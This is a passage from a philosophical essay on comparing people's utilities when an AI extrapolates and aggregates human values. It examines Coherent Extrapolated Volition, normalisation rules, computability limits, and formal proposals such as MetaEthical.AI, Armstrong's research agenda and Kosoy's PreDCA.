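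Yudkowsky acknowledged that different possible future versions of Fred would probably write different AIs. This may not matter much to someone who only wants an AI to bring about a good future, since any of several futures might be good enough. It matters more for a comparison, because the ranking can depend on how a person reaches their values. If Ben's degree of fulfilment is 0.5 by any values he might reach, and Ann's is 0.8 by the values she would reach in one way but 0.3 by those she would reach in another, then Ann ranks above Ben in the first case and below him in the second.

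We could average over her possible futures, but that requires a common utility scale. An agent unsure which of two utility functions is its own faces the same difficulty. Comparing one person's possible futures therefore raises the same problem as comparing two people, so the first premise of the hopeful argument depends on the second.

Philosophers have studied a similar idea as a theory of what is good for a person. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that someone's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. One objection in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is that someone who already knows a film would no longer want to see it. Railton's proposal answers this because, as a reader of the post pointed out, a person can recommend a film she has no wish to see again.

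David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single adviser could be fully informed. She would have to know what every life open to the person she advises is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance of others. Someone with vivid memories of city life can't know how an Amish life feels to a person who has never known anything else. If the adviser tries the lives in turn and remembers them, the earlier ones affect her view of the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to compare them using impressions formed from different points of view. An AI could simulate each life separately, but it would then have several evaluations on several scales.

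Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person might be so different that it is unclear why her opinion should decide what is good for the original. A similar problem affects measures of fulfilment. Suppose Jill has nearly everything she wants now, but her extrapolated self wants something that Jill would find incomprehensible. A score of 0.1 on the extrapolated scale would be no evidence that Jill's present preferences are frustrated, because it would measure the fulfilment of a different set of preferences.

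### The missing unit

If each person's reflection has only one possible result, and a system can find it, then each person has an extrapolated utility function, which represents the choices she would make among gambles after reflection. But the zero and unit of that function are still arbitrary.

Armstrong and Mindermann list this freedom among the reasons why behaviour doesn't fix a reward function. They call it unproblematic because rescaling a reward function doesn't change the order of anyone's preferences. That is right for an AI that serves one person, but an AI that serves both Ann and Ben might choose a with one scale and b with another.

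Extrapolation removes one source of error. If Ben opposes a plan only because he has misunderstood it, the AI can ignore his opposition without weighing it against anyone's support. Some conflicts would disappear this way, so fewer decisions would depend on comparing utility across people. But extrapolation doesn't provide a way to make the comparisons that remain.

One could calculate each person's degree of fulfilment from the extrapolated functions, since this doesn't require a shared unit. But extrapolation would make the choice of range more important, because better informed people can conceive of far better and far worse lives. Suppose Jill's utility is 5 and Ira's is 9 on scales from 0 to 10, so their degrees of fulfilment are 0.5 and 0.9. If both scales widen to run from −1,000 to 1,000 and their utilities stay the same, those degrees become about 0.5025 and 0.5045. The difference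 between them falls from 0.4 to 0.002, which makes the comparison harder.

If there is a fact about how people's utilities compare, as realists such as Ng believe, extrapolated people might learn enough about the brain to discover a unit for comparing them. But List showed that even with a complete set of measurements, comparing utilities requires an assumption about how utility produces the readings, and thinking faster wouldn't provide one. Imagining themselves in each other's place might not help either, because fully informed people can have conflicting extended preferences, as Olga and Neil did.

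### Agreeing on a scale

If there is no such fact, extrapolated people could still agree on a scale. Armstrong identifies one easy case, where the utility functions are exactly symmetric. If swapping Ann's and Ben's names changed nothing in the problem, there would be no reason to give either of them more weight. Real people's preferences are hardly ever symmetric, so Ann and Ben may each have an opinion about how to scale their utilities.

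In Ann and Ben's dispute over the house, the music room was the best plan if Ben's unit had less than twice the weight of Ann's, and sharing was best if it had between two and six times the weight. Suppose that after sincere reflection Ann thinks Ben's unit should have the same weight as hers, and Ben thinks it should have four times the weight. The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, so they share the house. But they could equally well have stated the weight of Ann's unit relative to Ben's. Ann would then say 1 and Ben 0.25, for an average of 0.625. That makes Ben's unit worth 1.6 of Ann's, so Ann gets her music room.

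The geometric mean gives the same answer whichever way they state their opinions. It makes Ben's unit worth exactly 2 of Ann's, and the two plans tie. Ann and Ben now have to choose among three methods of averaging, and they may disagree about that too. They would need a rule to average their opinions about the methods, and if they voted instead, they might disagree about whether each of them should have one vote. At every stage they need either unanimity or a rule imposed on them.

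Yudkowsky faced a version of this problem when he considered how CEV might revise itself. He worried that a rule requiring people to compromise would be almost impossible to remove if they had to compromise about removing it. He suggested letting a sufficiently strong win rewrite the whole process, but someone has to define "sufficiently strong" before the process starts. He accepted that the programmers have to choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final definitions of volition, though they might all lead to the same one.

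If every reasonable starting point led to the same scale, the choice of starting point wouldn't matter, so the scale would be hard to call arbitrary and a group would have a good reason to adopt it. But people could converge because they share a sense of fairness, in which case the scale would reflect how they think a group should treat its members rather than whose preferences are better fulfilled.

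The group could also avoid the need for a scale by trading. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* calls maximising total utility, taken literally, a "type error", but says that people can maximise an economic surplus and divide it fairly if they have something to transfer to each other. They could transfer money, or weight in the function that an AI maximises for the group. For example, Ann might accept less influence over the garden in return for the music room. They could make this trade without agreeing about whose preferences are better fulfilled, and its terms would depend on what each had to offer.

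### Three meanings of "computable"

Suppose the group has adopted the zero-one rule, so comparing two people requires only their degrees of fulfilment. Saying that a system could compute these degrees might mean that each has a definite value, that some procedure would find the value given unlimited time and memory, or that a real machine could find it. The search for a person's best and worst possible outcomes can fail in each of these senses.

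A person has no definite score if she has no best outcome, as with the miser whose utility rises without limit, or if nobody has specified which outcomes count as possible. *CEV-inspired models* suggests scoring her as 1 if the AI does exactly what she wants and 0 if it works entirely against her. This gives a definite range for a given AI, but a more capable AI could do more for her and more against her. Installing a better computer could therefore change her weight relative to other people, even if nobody's preferences changed.

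A score can also be well defined when no general procedure can find it. Consider agents that each care about one computer program. Such an agent assigns 1 to any outcome in which its program runs long enough to finish, 0 to any outcome in which the program stops before finishing, and −1 to an outcome in which someone destroys the computer. The program has not finished, so the agent's present utility is 0. If the program would finish after enough steps, the best outcome is worth 1 and the agent's degree of fulfilment is

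(0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

If the program would run for ever, no outcome is worth more than 0 and the degree of fulfilment is

(0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1.

We can check the utility of any particular outcome by running the program for the stated number of steps. But a procedure that calculated every such agent's degree of fulfilment would also determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. The example requires unlimited running time, however. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes, a system could in principle check them all.

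Checking every possible outcome is rarely feasible. Three hundred yes-or-no features can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system can avoid the search if an agent's wants are as simple as T's, because T's best outcome is the one where all ten conditions hold. But human wants interact, and satisfying one may make it physically impossible to satisfy another, so a system would often have to settle for the best outcome it could find.

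An incomplete search can distort a comparison. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a present life worth 8 and a worst outcome worth 0 on their own scales. Ann's true best outcome is worth 20 and Ben's is worth 10, so their scores are 0.4 and 0.8. If the system finds Ben's best outcome but finds nothing better than 10 for Ann, it will score them both at 0.8. It will overstate how fulfilled Ann is because her best outcome is hard to find.

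### Formal proposals

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is among the most detailed attempts to specify a procedure for extracting and merging people's values. The 2019 paper that introduced it, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal workings, compresses its behaviour well and represents the person as being as rational as possible. These criteria are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

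The program then simulates all the ways the person might continue. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that the program applies a social welfare function to the utility functions of these possible future selves. It gives a future self more weight if that self is likely, if it satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and if its values haven't changed for unrelated reasons such as noise or bias. Finally, the program applies a social welfare function to everyone's results, so it has to combine different utility functions twice, first within each person and then between people.

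A reader of the summary noticed that the social welfare function only ranks outcomes, so it can't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed that the utility functions would have to cover lotteries. That would give each person a cardinal utility function, but the program would still need a rule to relate one person's unit to another's. The same reader pointed out that merging two outcomes that everyone regards as the same changes the distances between people's rankings and can change the compromise. Ku replied that the first version takes the list of outcomes as given.

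The only step Ku knew of that no computer could carry out exactly was calculating Kolmogorov complexity, and Ku suggested using a finite approximation instead. The rest should be computable, though Ku described its computational complexity as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". Even if Ku is right, the procedure is computable only in principle.

In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku answered a reader who worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play. Ku would extrapolate only a person's reasoning about what to value, not the whole person, biases included. This may remove some of the spread that Yudkowsky described, but it requires a way to separate reasoning from bias. People whose standards leave a question open could also still reason to different answers.

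Armstrong's own proposal starts from the comparisons people make in their thoughts, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* calls these partial preferences and describes how Armstrong would combine them. He sorts them into levels, with preferences about what to prefer above preferences about the world, and works from the top down until he has one utility function. Each partial preference has a weight based on its intensity, and a wish to be more generous can increase the weight of the person's generous desires. Armstrong would look in a person's own mind for the exchange rate between her wants, since she often has to trade one off against another.

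No single mind contains both Ann's wants and Ben's. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers weighting each person's utility function by some individual measure of intensity and adding up the results. This would set the scale only if the same reading meant the same intensity in everyone, an assumption List's sceptic did not accept. The post also notes that many people have preferences about how others live, such as which religion they practise. If these count, Ann's fulfilment may depend on what Ben believes, and it could be low even if everything in her own life goes as she wishes.

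Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence suggests another way to infer an agent's utility function. A system could look for the function that the agent's behaviour serves unusually well, while giving less credit to complicated functions. Kosoy has included a method for identifying agents and their utility functions in PreDCA, a proposed protocol for an AI that assists its users. But the measure of how well a policy serves a function depends only on which other policies do at least as well, and doubling the function doesn't change which policies those are. The doubled function may take slightly longer to write down, so a preference for simple functions could select one scale over another. But that choice would depend on the programming language, which has nothing to do with how much Ben cares about his workshop.

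These methods could extract a utility function for each person and leave the scale to a normalisation rule, as *CEV-inspired models* does. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* proposes a rule that starts from the "random dictator" policy, which picks one person's utility function at random and maximises it. Each function's unit is the amount by which its own best policy improves on the random dictator. In the dispute over the house, a random dictator is equally likely to choose the music room or the workshop, so the policy is worth 20 on average to Ann and 5 to Ben. Ann's best plan is worth 20 more than that to her, and Ben's is worth 5 more to him. One point on Ben's original scale therefore counts for four on Ann's, and sharing has the highest total.

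The possibility of burning down the house doesn't affect this result, because neither of them would choose it. The rule therefore avoids one of the main defects of range normalisation, but it still stipulates that everyone has the same amount to gain by becoming dictator.

### Extrapolating an agent that wants almost nothing

Extrapolation could improve the comparison between T and the deprived woman who had given up eight of her ten wants. If she would want those eight things again once she knew what her life could be like, her extrapolated degree of fulfilment is 0.2 rather than 1, which is lower than T's 0.9. Mark, who wants only to sit on the couch, might want to play tennis again if he could think without his depression. In both cases, the person's memories, abilities and hopes give the AI some basis for adding wants they don't have now.

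L has no such basis. If it knew more, it might learn that the fuse is old and want someone to replace it, but only to keep the lamp on. If it thought faster, it would find better ways to protect the lamp. It has no wish to be a different kind of agent and no suppressed interest in anything else. Extrapolation would leave its utility function unchanged, so L would still be ahead of T.

A wholly indifferent agent has no instrumental wants, because no outcome is worth pursuing to it. New information can change what it expects to happen but gives it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Its extrapolated utility function would therefore be constant, so its degree of fulfilment would remain undefined. Any preferences it had after extrapolation would come from the extrapolation process.

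Animals are harder to classify. A reader of *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* considered the CEV of a dog and imagined a paradise in which humans had made dogs immortal, more intelligent and free of any dominance hierarchy. The dogs probably wouldn't complain, but the reader admitted that this was a human idea of a good life, since actual dogs want to be the leader and to eat endless raw meat. The reader then asked whether *C. elegans*, a microscopic worm, would become more intelligent when extrapolated.

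If the worm stays as it is, it may have few wants, all easily met, and score higher than most people, but its score may fall almost to 0 if it becomes intelligent enough to want music and friendship. Its present preferences don't determine which score we should calculate. Yudkowsky imagined a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves, and said that calling this an extrapolation of Fred's volition would not make it one. Replacing the worm with a music lover and recording what the music lover wants seems to be the same mistake in the other direction.
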